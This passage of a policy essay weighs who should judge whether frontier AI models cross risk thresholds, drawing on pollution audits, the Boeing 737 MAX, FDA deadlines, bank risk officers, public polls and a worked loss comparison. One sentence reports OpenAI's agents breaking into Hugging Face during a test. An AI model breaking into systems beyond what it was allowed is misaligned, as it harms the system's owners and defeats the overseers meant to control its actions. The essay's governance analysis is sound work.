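| Average payment for an audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |

The payments help explain the false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the normal system probably did not take all the measurements. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so hiring better firms does not fully explain the improvement.

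Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them, and an honest evaluator of AI models would probably need similar backing.

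The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

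This is the best available evidence for taking the choice of evaluator away from AI companies. The conflict of interest is the same, and the reforms cost roughly $1,300 per plant against tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300. But the system would need changes to work for AI. With only a handful of leading developers and qualified evaluators, random assignment would keep pairing the same ones. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books, which would suit AI better than a new draw for every model.

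Repeating the measurements would also be harder than it is for boiler smoke, which two teams can measure with the same standard equipment. Two good teams testing an AI model may get different answers because one found a better way to bring out its abilities, or because the company updated the model between the tests. Companies could at least keep an unchanged copy of each model they submit, so that a second team could rerun a sample of the tests. That would expose skipped or careless work, but not a bad test, since both teams could get the same misleading result. An accuracy bonus would then reward them for it.

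The researchers could also detect the cheating in Gujarat because they had data from hundreds of plants, which showed readings clustered just below the limit. AI companies make only a few threshold determinations a year. Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by slightly less than its threshold of two. That estimate may have been honest, but a single estimate cannot show whether there is a similar pattern.

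### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Dario Amodei has proposed regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers. Boeing's own employees, called authorised representatives, check on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs meet the agency's rules.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had designed MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions, to act on the reading from a single sensor. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

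Boeing never submitted certification documents on changes that greatly increased the software's ability to lower the plane's nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that government staff involved in flight tests learned of the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Part of the failure was therefore poor communication within the government.

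*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes four cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to serve the FAA's interests. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

In the first case, in 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to Boeing's notes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In another case, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

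In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and the effect of faulty sensor data. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not deal with the concerns properly, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. In the remaining case, a representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which the warning meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work.

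These employees had reason to be cautious about speaking up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

Not all of this broke the rules. Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result, for example. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that the certification system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. This is more worrying than simple rule-breaking, because stricter enforcement of the existing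 process would not have been enough.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. It limits the FAA's power to delegate decisions about new safety-critical features that the agency has not yet examined. The employees who act for the FAA still work for the manufacturer, but the FAA must approve each of them, and the Act prohibits companies from interfering with their work.

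One disaster shows how delegation can fail but not how often it does. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that 2017 was the safest year on record for global aviation, with about 50 deaths among 4.1 billion passengers, or 12.2 per billion. The FAA was already delegating heavily by then. Ending delegation would not have solved everything either, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had several times overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. There is a much stronger case against letting company staff judge a new feature that the regulator does not understand than against delegation in general.

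AI safety officers, like Boeing's representatives, work for the company they check. But Boeing's representatives could report to a regulator that had the power to refuse to certify the plane. In the United States, no agency has a comparable duty to certify AI models. The FAA also had detailed technical rules and decades of accident data, whereas an AI regulator would have to rely on tests whose meaning experts still dispute. Delegation would be riskier for AI because officials would be less likely to notice a bad judgment.

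The most useful lesson for AI is that a company should have to report any result that could change a determination, even if no form requires it, and reopen the determination when it changes the product. Boeing made MCAS more powerful a year before the plane was certified, and AI companies change their models much more often, through further training or new tools. A determination should apply to a named version of a model with a particular set of tools and safeguards.

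Certification before sale would also come too late for some AI risks. An airliner endangers passengers only once it carries them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. With AI, regulators might not get the second chance that the FAA had with the 737 MAX, which it left in service after the first crash and grounded only after the second.

### Drug reviews near a deadline

Even a regulator that makes every judgment itself has to decide when to end a review. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews, and in return the FDA has agreed to time targets. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the targets in 2008 were to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months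 in 2001. No law required the FDA to meet the deadlines, but it had good reason to try because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined the effect on safety in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times:

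| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. The researchers revised their data and stood by their conclusion, and Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in another study in 2012. So there is reasonable evidence that last-minute approvals carried more risk, but the original figures are a poor guide to how much more.

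Deadlines may be only part of the cause. Drugs with worrying trial results take longer to review, so they are more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. If that were the only explanation, drugs approved after their deadlines should have done at least as badly, but KFF Health News reports that drugs given additional time and scrutiny had fewer safety problems. The extra time may have let reviewers find problems or companies fix them. It may also have led the FDA to reject the worst drugs, so that those approved late were safer as a group.

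The comparison counts the harm from approving drugs too quickly but not the benefit to patients of getting good drugs sooner. The results are a reason to watch decisions made close to a deadline, but they do not show that the FDA should have returned to 33-month reviews.

AI reviewers would probably feel more deadline pressure than drug reviewers. The June 2026 executive order provides for 30 days of government access and Senator Warner's bill for 45, compared with the FDA's 10 months. Drug reviewers also receive the results of clinical trials that follow established methods, while an AI reviewer may have to build a new test first. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months on its Zero Energy network. A short deadline could lead reviewers to use older tests that they can finish in time but that no longer reveal what the newest models can do.

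A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but under most of the AI proposals in Congress, a model can be released if nobody acts. The FDA's deadlines put pressure on reviewers even though they were not legally binding, so calling an AI regulator's deadline a target would not remove that pressure. The regulator could have a second team review the decisions made in the last few days before a deadline, and publish how often that team disagreed.

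Drug regulators also have more chances to correct a mistake than AI regulators would. Doctors report side effects for years after approval, and the FDA can add a warning or withdraw the drug. Companies replace AI models within months, so a slow regulator could finish its investigation after most customers had moved to a newer version.

### Risk officers at banks

The 2008 financial crisis provides evidence on whether a company's own staff can restrain it. Large banks employ chief risk officers to monitor potential losses and object when traders or lenders take too much risk. Some of these officers are among the bank's most senior executives, while others have little influence.

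In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of risk controls at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. The index, based on information they collected by hand, includes whether each bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

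Banks that scored higher in 2006, before the crisis, had bought fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later caused huge losses. They also traded less in derivatives kept off their balance sheets and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* adds that these banks had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to extreme losses.

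This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to have powerful safety officers, but the study is better evidence of an association than of a cause, because strong risk officers were not randomly assigned to banks. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank could have done almost as well with a weaker officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by allowing for differences in size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay depended on performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that did not change. But a bank's culture can change. If a new chief executive strengthened the risk office and sold the riskiest investments, the risk office would still look effective in the data. The researchers also used a statistical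 method that allows for risk and risk controls influencing each other over time, but it depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm.

The index suggests that outsiders should ask whether an AI safety officer is one of the company's top executives, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the officer meets a board committee that understands the subject. A job title reveals little, because a company can appoint an officer and then ignore them. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish most of this information without disclosing anything about their models.

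Researchers could not easily repeat the study for AI. There are too few frontier developers to compare statistically, and they reorganise quickly, as OpenAI did when it divided up its Preparedness team. Banks also make losses of all sizes, so researchers can measure their risk from loans and share prices without waiting for a collapse. AI companies have no such record of smaller losses for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

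A bank's risk officer also has an easier case to make to the chief executive, because the bank itself loses money when its investments fail. An AI safety officer who argues for delay may be asking the company to give up revenue for the benefit of strangers, so they would need more protection from dismissal than a bank's risk officer.

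## Who is entitled to set the acceptable level of risk

Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold depends on what it can do and how likely it is to cause harm, which are factual questions. It also depends on a value judgment about how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Test results cannot supply that judgment, so a safety officer who wants to delay a release to protect those people needs some idea of how much risk they should have to bear.

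Some industries keep these questions apart by having a regulator set the acceptable level as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An engineer can then estimate whether a design meets the limit without deciding whether the limit is right, but frontier AI has no such number.

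### How wording settles a question of value

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company does not define "severe", so whoever applies the threshold decides whether, for example, a week without power in one city is severe.

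The word "additional" leaves out harm that attackers could have caused anyway. "Expected" harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. Someone who thinks society should take special care to avoid catastrophes would reject that equivalence. The company made all these choices before anyone ran a test, and no test result could show that they were wrong.

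People can agree on how much risk a model creates and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous. Suppose evaluators all estimate that a model creates a 1% chance of a biological attack that kills 200 people and injures few others. OpenAI's framework does not cover this attack because it is limited to harms with thousands of casualties. California's law could cover it, since the law counts a material risk of more than 50 deaths as catastrophic.

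### Why expertise is not enough

An engineer may be the best person to estimate that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. But whether the people in the valley below should live with that risk for cheaper electricity is not an engineering question, and the engineer's opinion on it should count no more than theirs.

A surgeon explains the risks of an operation, and the patient decides whether to have it. People cannot individually accept or refuse the risks of frontier AI, because someone who never uses a model could still die in a pandemic engineered with its help. Somebody therefore has to decide what risk is acceptable for everyone, and knowing the most about AI does not entitle anyone to make that decision.

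Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a kind of threshold that would make the value judgment visible. It might require that an AI system add no more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A public body could choose both figures, and experts could estimate whether a model stays within them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the acceptable level of risk.

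Until experts can estimate such probabilities reliably, a risk threshold could still be used indirectly, to help set capability thresholds that evaluators can test.

Experts mostly reject leaving the choice to companies. In autumn 2024, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

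| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The last of these scores was the lowest in the survey. Yet the experts were fairly willing to let companies verify whether a system had exceeded a threshold (0.79), but preferred accredited third parties (1.28). This fits the idea that companies are better qualified to answer the factual question than the value question. The comparison is rough, because the statement about setting thresholds specified that companies would do it alone.

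Some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. Lack of knowledge is a good reason not to ask a random citizen to interpret a hacking test, but that citizen's view of how many deaths are worth risking should still count.

### The case for leaving it to companies

One objection is that facts and values are hard to separate in practice. Evaluators make value judgments whenever they decide how long to search for a dangerous ability or what to do with an uncertain result. For example, METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was just under the company's threshold of two, but the range of uncertainty extended above it. If METR's measure is fair, a rule based on the central estimate would clear the models, while a rule that requires the whole range to lie below the threshold would not. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to clear a model that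 has crossed the threshold or to fail to clear one that hasn't.

A public body could choose the rule for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold in advance and leave evaluators to apply it. The EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to add a safety margin to their own criteria, to allow for weak testing, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. With such a rule, evaluators would make far fewer value judgments, though they would still have to make some because no rule can anticipate every odd result.

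Defenders of company thresholds can also point out that legislatures have passed up the chance to set an acceptable level of risk. Elected officials in California and New York considered letting courts enforce a ban on unreasonable risk, then chose to rely on the companies' own frameworks. This gives the companies more democratic backing than their critics tend to admit, but the backing is limited because those officials never approved any particular level of risk and answer only to voters in their own states.

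The companies' best argument for setting the level themselves is that they cannot wait for someone else to do it. A company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and either choice implies some view of how much risk is acceptable. This justifies a provisional decision until someone better placed can make one, but it does not justify keeping the level vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company will operate with some tolerance for risk whether or not it states one, and recommends that companies state the maximum risk they would accept for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity.

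Even a company that did this could not decide how much risk the whole industry may create. If five companies each accepted an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%. Comparisons with rivals make the problem worse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers keep measuring marginal risk against a rising baseline, the total can grow without anyone noticing. Only a body with authority over all the companies could set a limit on the total.

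### The Seoul commitments and what followed

Governments accepted company-set thresholds at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made voluntary promises, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

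The companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". This left each company to decide whom to trust and when to consult its government. Each company also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including the public, took part in assessing risks.

The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said AI models could pose severe risks if they were able to help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would decide what they would not release and governments would decide where risks become severe. The countries aimed to discuss proposals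 at the next summit, in France.

During that summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held a workshop on risk thresholds. The OECD's account, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants thought thresholds were "laden with value judgements" and that a numerical probability could hide those judgements. Some doubted that aviation's precise limits could work for a technology with so little accident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The workshop left open questions, including how to govern thresholds effectively.

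Governments have since been more specific about harms than about acceptable probabilities. The American state laws define a catastrophe by deaths and damage but set no maximum probability of one. The EU lets companies propose their own criteria, subject to the Commission's objections, and the White House has not published its thresholds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that Chinese, European and other efforts share the idea that somebody should test for the gravest dangers before release, but it is much easier to agree on testing than on how bad the results may be.

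### What could entitle a body to decide

An official, a trustee and an auditor might each claim a right to set the level, but on different grounds.

| Ground | Company | Mission trust | Auditor | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | None | None | None | Indirect, through the officials who appoint its head |
| Legal mandate | Some laws leave thresholds to it | Company charter, not public law | At most, to check compliance | Yes, if a legislature gives it the task |
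| Fair procedure | Its own rules, which it can rewrite | Private deliberation | A published standard, if one exists | Notice, hearing and appeal, if the law requires them |
| Published reasons | Often, with redactions | Rarely | Often, with redactions | Varies; no written finding in June 2026 |
| Consent of those affected | Customers only | None | None | Indirect, from voters; none from people abroad |
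| Accountability for error | Lawsuits and lost sales, up to what it owns | Other trustees; reputation | Reputation, or a licence | Courts, legislators and voters |

An agency has the strongest claim to set the acceptable level of risk, but only if a law gives it that task and requires it to explain its decisions. When the Commerce Department ordered two Anthropic models off the market, it answered to an elected president but gave the company no written reasons. An elected government is entitled to make rules about risk, but its orders can still be illegitimate if it doesn't explain them.

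A company's strongest claim to set the acceptable level of risk is that it publishes its reasons. Anthropic, for instance, explains its decisions at much greater length than the Commerce Department did. But a company is least accountable for the largest harms, because it can lose no more than it owns.

Trustees are more impartial than executives, but that does not give them a mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. Judges, who are also impartial, hold office under public law, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors.

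An auditor needs little legitimacy to answer a factual question, because other experts can check its methods and evidence. It needs much more if it also decides what counts as safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress would be handing that value judgment to private firms unless the official who licenses them first specified how to weigh the two.

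None of these bodies has the consent of everyone at risk. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 US adults, 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI.

### Whom the public wants to decide

Polls suggest that few Americans want AI companies to have the final say. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, "even if AI companies disagree", while 15% chose the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans supported the government almost equally, at 53% and 52%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

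Verasight did not offer a court, an independent body or an international body as an answer, and it ran the survey on 18 and 19 June, while Claude Fable 5 was offline. It also asked whom people trusted more in that dispute "to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% did not feel familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People were more willing to say who should have authority than whom they trusted to judge this particular model.

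Polling in Anthropic's own *Public Record* also found low trust in AI companies. Only 15% of Americans trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and more than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI. The sample was 2,228 US adults, according to Goargula AI News (2026).

Many people may think that an elected government has the right to set the acceptable level of risk but still expect it to choose badly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and the federal government's net score of −28 was worse than the AI companies' −14. The question was about using AI, not regulating it, but the result is a reason not to read the Verasight figures as confidence in officials.

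*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, more people chose "None of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose one of the proposed arrangements, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. This is only indirect evidence, because operating a system is different from limiting its risk. But it suggests that some of the support for government in other polls with fewer options comes from people who would prefer a shared arrangement if offered one.

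### People in other countries

These surveys left out most of the people at risk. A pathogen made with the help of a Californian company's model could kill people in Nigeria or Peru, who cannot vote for the officials who regulate that company. The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, so the United States government is the one most entitled to comment on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum wants a discussion among "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle", but the participants it names are developers, deployers and regulators, which leaves out bystanders abroad.

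A country with few doctors and hospitals would suffer more from an outbreak but might also gain more from a capable model, so an American limit on risk would not necessarily be too lax for it.

People abroad can get little protection from their own governments acting alone, since even the EU controls only its own market. Shared thresholds would protect them more directly, and Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that promised to develop such thresholds. But most countries did not sign, including China, which attended the summit.

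American opinion may be less of an obstacle to an international arrangement than politicians assume. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% of respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, yet multinational partnerships were among the most popular choices.

Until governments agree on shared thresholds, American lawmakers could require whoever sets the acceptable level of risk to count a death abroad the same as a death at home, and to consult other governments before raising that level. People abroad would still have no vote, but a regulator could no longer make a model look acceptable by ignoring the harm it might do to them.

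## Dividing the decision among several bodies, with a worked comparison

Even if a legislature set the acceptable level of risk, someone would still have to judge whether a particular model was within it, usually from imperfect tests. A calculation with invented numbers can show when it matters who makes that judgment.

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a capability threshold and is too dangerous to release. Clearing a dangerous model would cause society a loss of 100, and holding back a harmless one would cause a loss of 5. The company would bear all of the 5 but only 10 of the 100, while a neutral outsider would count both losses in full.

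The cut-off for holding a model back is again the loss from a mistaken hold divided by the sum of the two losses. That is 5/(10 + 5), or 33%, for the company and 5/(100 + 5), or 4.8%, for the outsider.

### Good tests and poor tests

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the tests give the right answer 95% of the time. The tests flag 190 of the dangerous models and miss 10. They wrongly flag 40 of the 800 harmless ones. A flagged model has an 83% chance of being dangerous (190 out of 230), and a cleared one has a 1.3% chance (10 out of 770). The company and the outsider would both hold back the flagged models and release the rest. Society loses 100 for each of the 10 missed models and 5 for each of the 40 mistaken holds, an average of 1.2 per model across all 1,000.

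If the tests are right only 70% of the time, they miss 60 dangerous models and wrongly flag 240 harmless ones. A flagged model now has a 37% chance of being dangerous, and a cleared one has a 9.7% chance. The company still follows the tests, at an average loss of 7.2. The outsider considers 9.7% too risky and holds back everything, at a loss of 5 for each of the 800 harmless models, or an average of 4.0 across all 1,000 models.

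| Who decides | Accuracy of tests | What they do | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 95% | Follows the tests | 1.2 |
| Neutral outsider | 95% | Follows the tests | 1.2 |
| Company | 70% | Follows the tests | 7.2 |
| Neutral outsider | 70% | Holds back every model | 4.0 |

With the better (95%) tests, the loss is the same whether the company or the outsider decides. With the poorer (70%) tests, moving the decision from the company to the outsider reduces the loss by 3.2. Giving the outsider the better tests reduces it by another 2.8, so access to better tests matters almost as much as who decides. A law that took the decision from a company with 95% tests and gave it to an outsider with 70% tests would more than triple the loss.

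In this example, the company and the outsider make the same decisions whenever the tests are more than 83% accurate. Below 67%, the company releases even the models that the tests flag. At 65%, for instance, a flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous, which is just under the company's cut-off, so the company would release everything, at an average loss of 20. The outsider's loss would still be 4.0. The company's bias therefore does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

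A government could instead leave the company in charge and make it bear more of the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies liability for severe harms as the way to attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. In the example with 70% tests, the company would have to bear about 47 of the 100, instead of 10, before it held back models that the tests had cleared. Imposing that share through liability would be hard when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

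Outsiders can be biased too. Officials get blamed for a disaster but seldom for holding back a harmless model. An official who felt only 1 of the 5 units of loss from a mistaken hold would hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Even a model cleared by a 95% accurate test has a 1.3% chance, so this official would block everything. The average loss would be 4.0, compared with 1.2 if the company decided.

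### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats danger as a yes-or-no question, but a model may be slightly or extremely dangerous. It combines the judgments on capability and safeguards, and it allows only release or a hold, though in practice a company can add safeguards or release a model to a limited group. It also leaves out what rivals have released and how long testing takes.

Nobody knows how accurate the real tests are. The company also may not always be biased towards unrestricted release. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that AI companies have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", which could lead them to exaggerate how dangerous a model is. The expert saw this as another reason for governments to be able to test models themselves.

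The losses of 100 and 5 are value judgments, and a body that assigned a much larger loss to delay would release more models on the same evidence.

### The company proposes and an outsider approves

Sharing the decision can help when each side has only poor tests. Suppose the company submits the models that its 70%-accurate test clears, and the outsider checks them with a different 70%-accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to the company's. If both tests clear a model, its chance of being dangerous falls to 4.4%, just low enough for the outsider to approve it. Out of 1,000 models, 18 dangerous ones would be approved and 408 harmless ones blocked. The average loss is 3.8, slightly lower than if the outsider decided alone and much lower than if the company did.

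This improvement depends on the two tests being wrong in different cases. If both rely on the same flawed benchmark, the second test adds no information. An outside evaluator who didn't realise this would approve every model the company submitted, and the loss would return to 7.2. The evaluator should therefore design some tests of its own, even if the company's tests look better.

Needing approval could also make the company less careful. Suppose its test flags a model but the outsider's test clears it. The two results cancel out, leaving a 20% chance of danger, which the company is willing to accept. It therefore has a reason to submit flagged models too, in the hope that the outsider clears them. An outsider who saw only the submissions would no longer learn anything from them and would have to refuse them all. A company seeking approval should have to hand over its test results along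 with the model.

Approval causes the most delay, because even harmless models have to wait. The wait can also interrupt work inside the company. Fortune relays a report that the US government's unpublished review framework would keep submitted models in high-security environments for 30 days and limit employees' access to them. That could prevent theft or misuse, but it could also keep engineers from fixing problems the reviewers find. Companies would also struggle to prepare for approval under what Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

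If an approved model caused a disaster, the company would cite the approval in its defense. The outsider would share the blame and might become too cautious, like the official in the example. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring both sides to publish their reasons and by keeping the company liable for anything it concealed.

### The company decides and an outsider may stop it

If the company may release a model unless an outsider objects, most harmless models reach users on time. Responsibility is also clearer, because the company made the decision and cannot describe the outsider's silence as approval.

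The weakness is that the outsider has to find the problem in time. Suppose the outsider in the previous example can examine only half the models before release, and the others go ahead on the company's judgment. The average loss rises from 3.8 to 5.5, compared with 3.9 if the unexamined models had to wait. This comparison is slightly unfair to the power to stop, because it counts a short wait as equal to a permanent hold, but it shows how much an overworked reviewer's effectiveness depends on what happens to the models it doesn't examine.

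An outsider whose only power is to stop a release can also avoid blame by not looking very hard. A public record of which models it examined, what it saw and when would make that harder. The outsider would also need a legal right to see evidence before release.

A power to stop releases is probably the better choice for models well below any threshold, where delaying every release would do more harm than the few mistakes it prevented. Requiring approval is easier to justify when a company's own tests can no longer rule out a severe danger. A law could use both, with a published test result or a large increase in capability triggering the switch.

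Either arrangement needs an outsider who can work quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. The small number of companies makes this plausible, but each company releases several models a year, and the government would still have to hire the specialists.

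### Different bodies for capability and safeguards

A third option is to give each half of the decision to the people who know most about it. An intelligence agency may be the best judge of whether a model would help a hostile state's hackers, while software security specialists may be better at judging whether the company's filters can stop them. The June 2026 executive order moves towards this by having the director of the National Security Agency judge only the model's capability.

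Dividing the work this way can shorten the review, because both bodies can start at the same time and a model that is clearly below the threshold needs only the first body's decision. But a dangerous model can be released if either the first body wrongly finds it below the threshold or the second wrongly finds its safeguards adequate. If each body makes such a mistake 5% of the time, independently, a model that is both capable of severe harm and badly protected has a 9.75% chance of release. If two bodies with the same independent error rate each had to approve the whole case, that chance would be 0.25%.

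The results reverse for a model that has not crossed the threshold and is well protected. Two bodies that both have to approve it would hold it back 9.75% of the time, while the divided review would do so 0.25% of the time. Dividing the question therefore suits a society that worries more about mistaken holds than about mistaken clearances.

The two halves are also hard to separate. Safeguards that work against an amateur using a weak model might fail against a skilled attacker using a strong one, so the second body needs the first body's detailed findings as well as its verdict. After a disaster, each could blame the other for misunderstanding its part. One body should therefore have to sign the combined conclusion, and the safeguards team should examine both models that cross a threshold and models that come close.

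### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to divide up the checking of their models but not the decision to release them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for them, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

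| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
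| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the others and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord carries no penalty, and none of the four layers includes an explicit right to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but none of the layers lets one company inspect another, so each will mostly police itself.

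The auditor's task is also narrower than deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A control that detects dangerous abilities could work as intended, and the executives could then decide that the danger was acceptable. The auditor would have no failure of the control to report, and the accord does not call for an opinion on the executives' decision.

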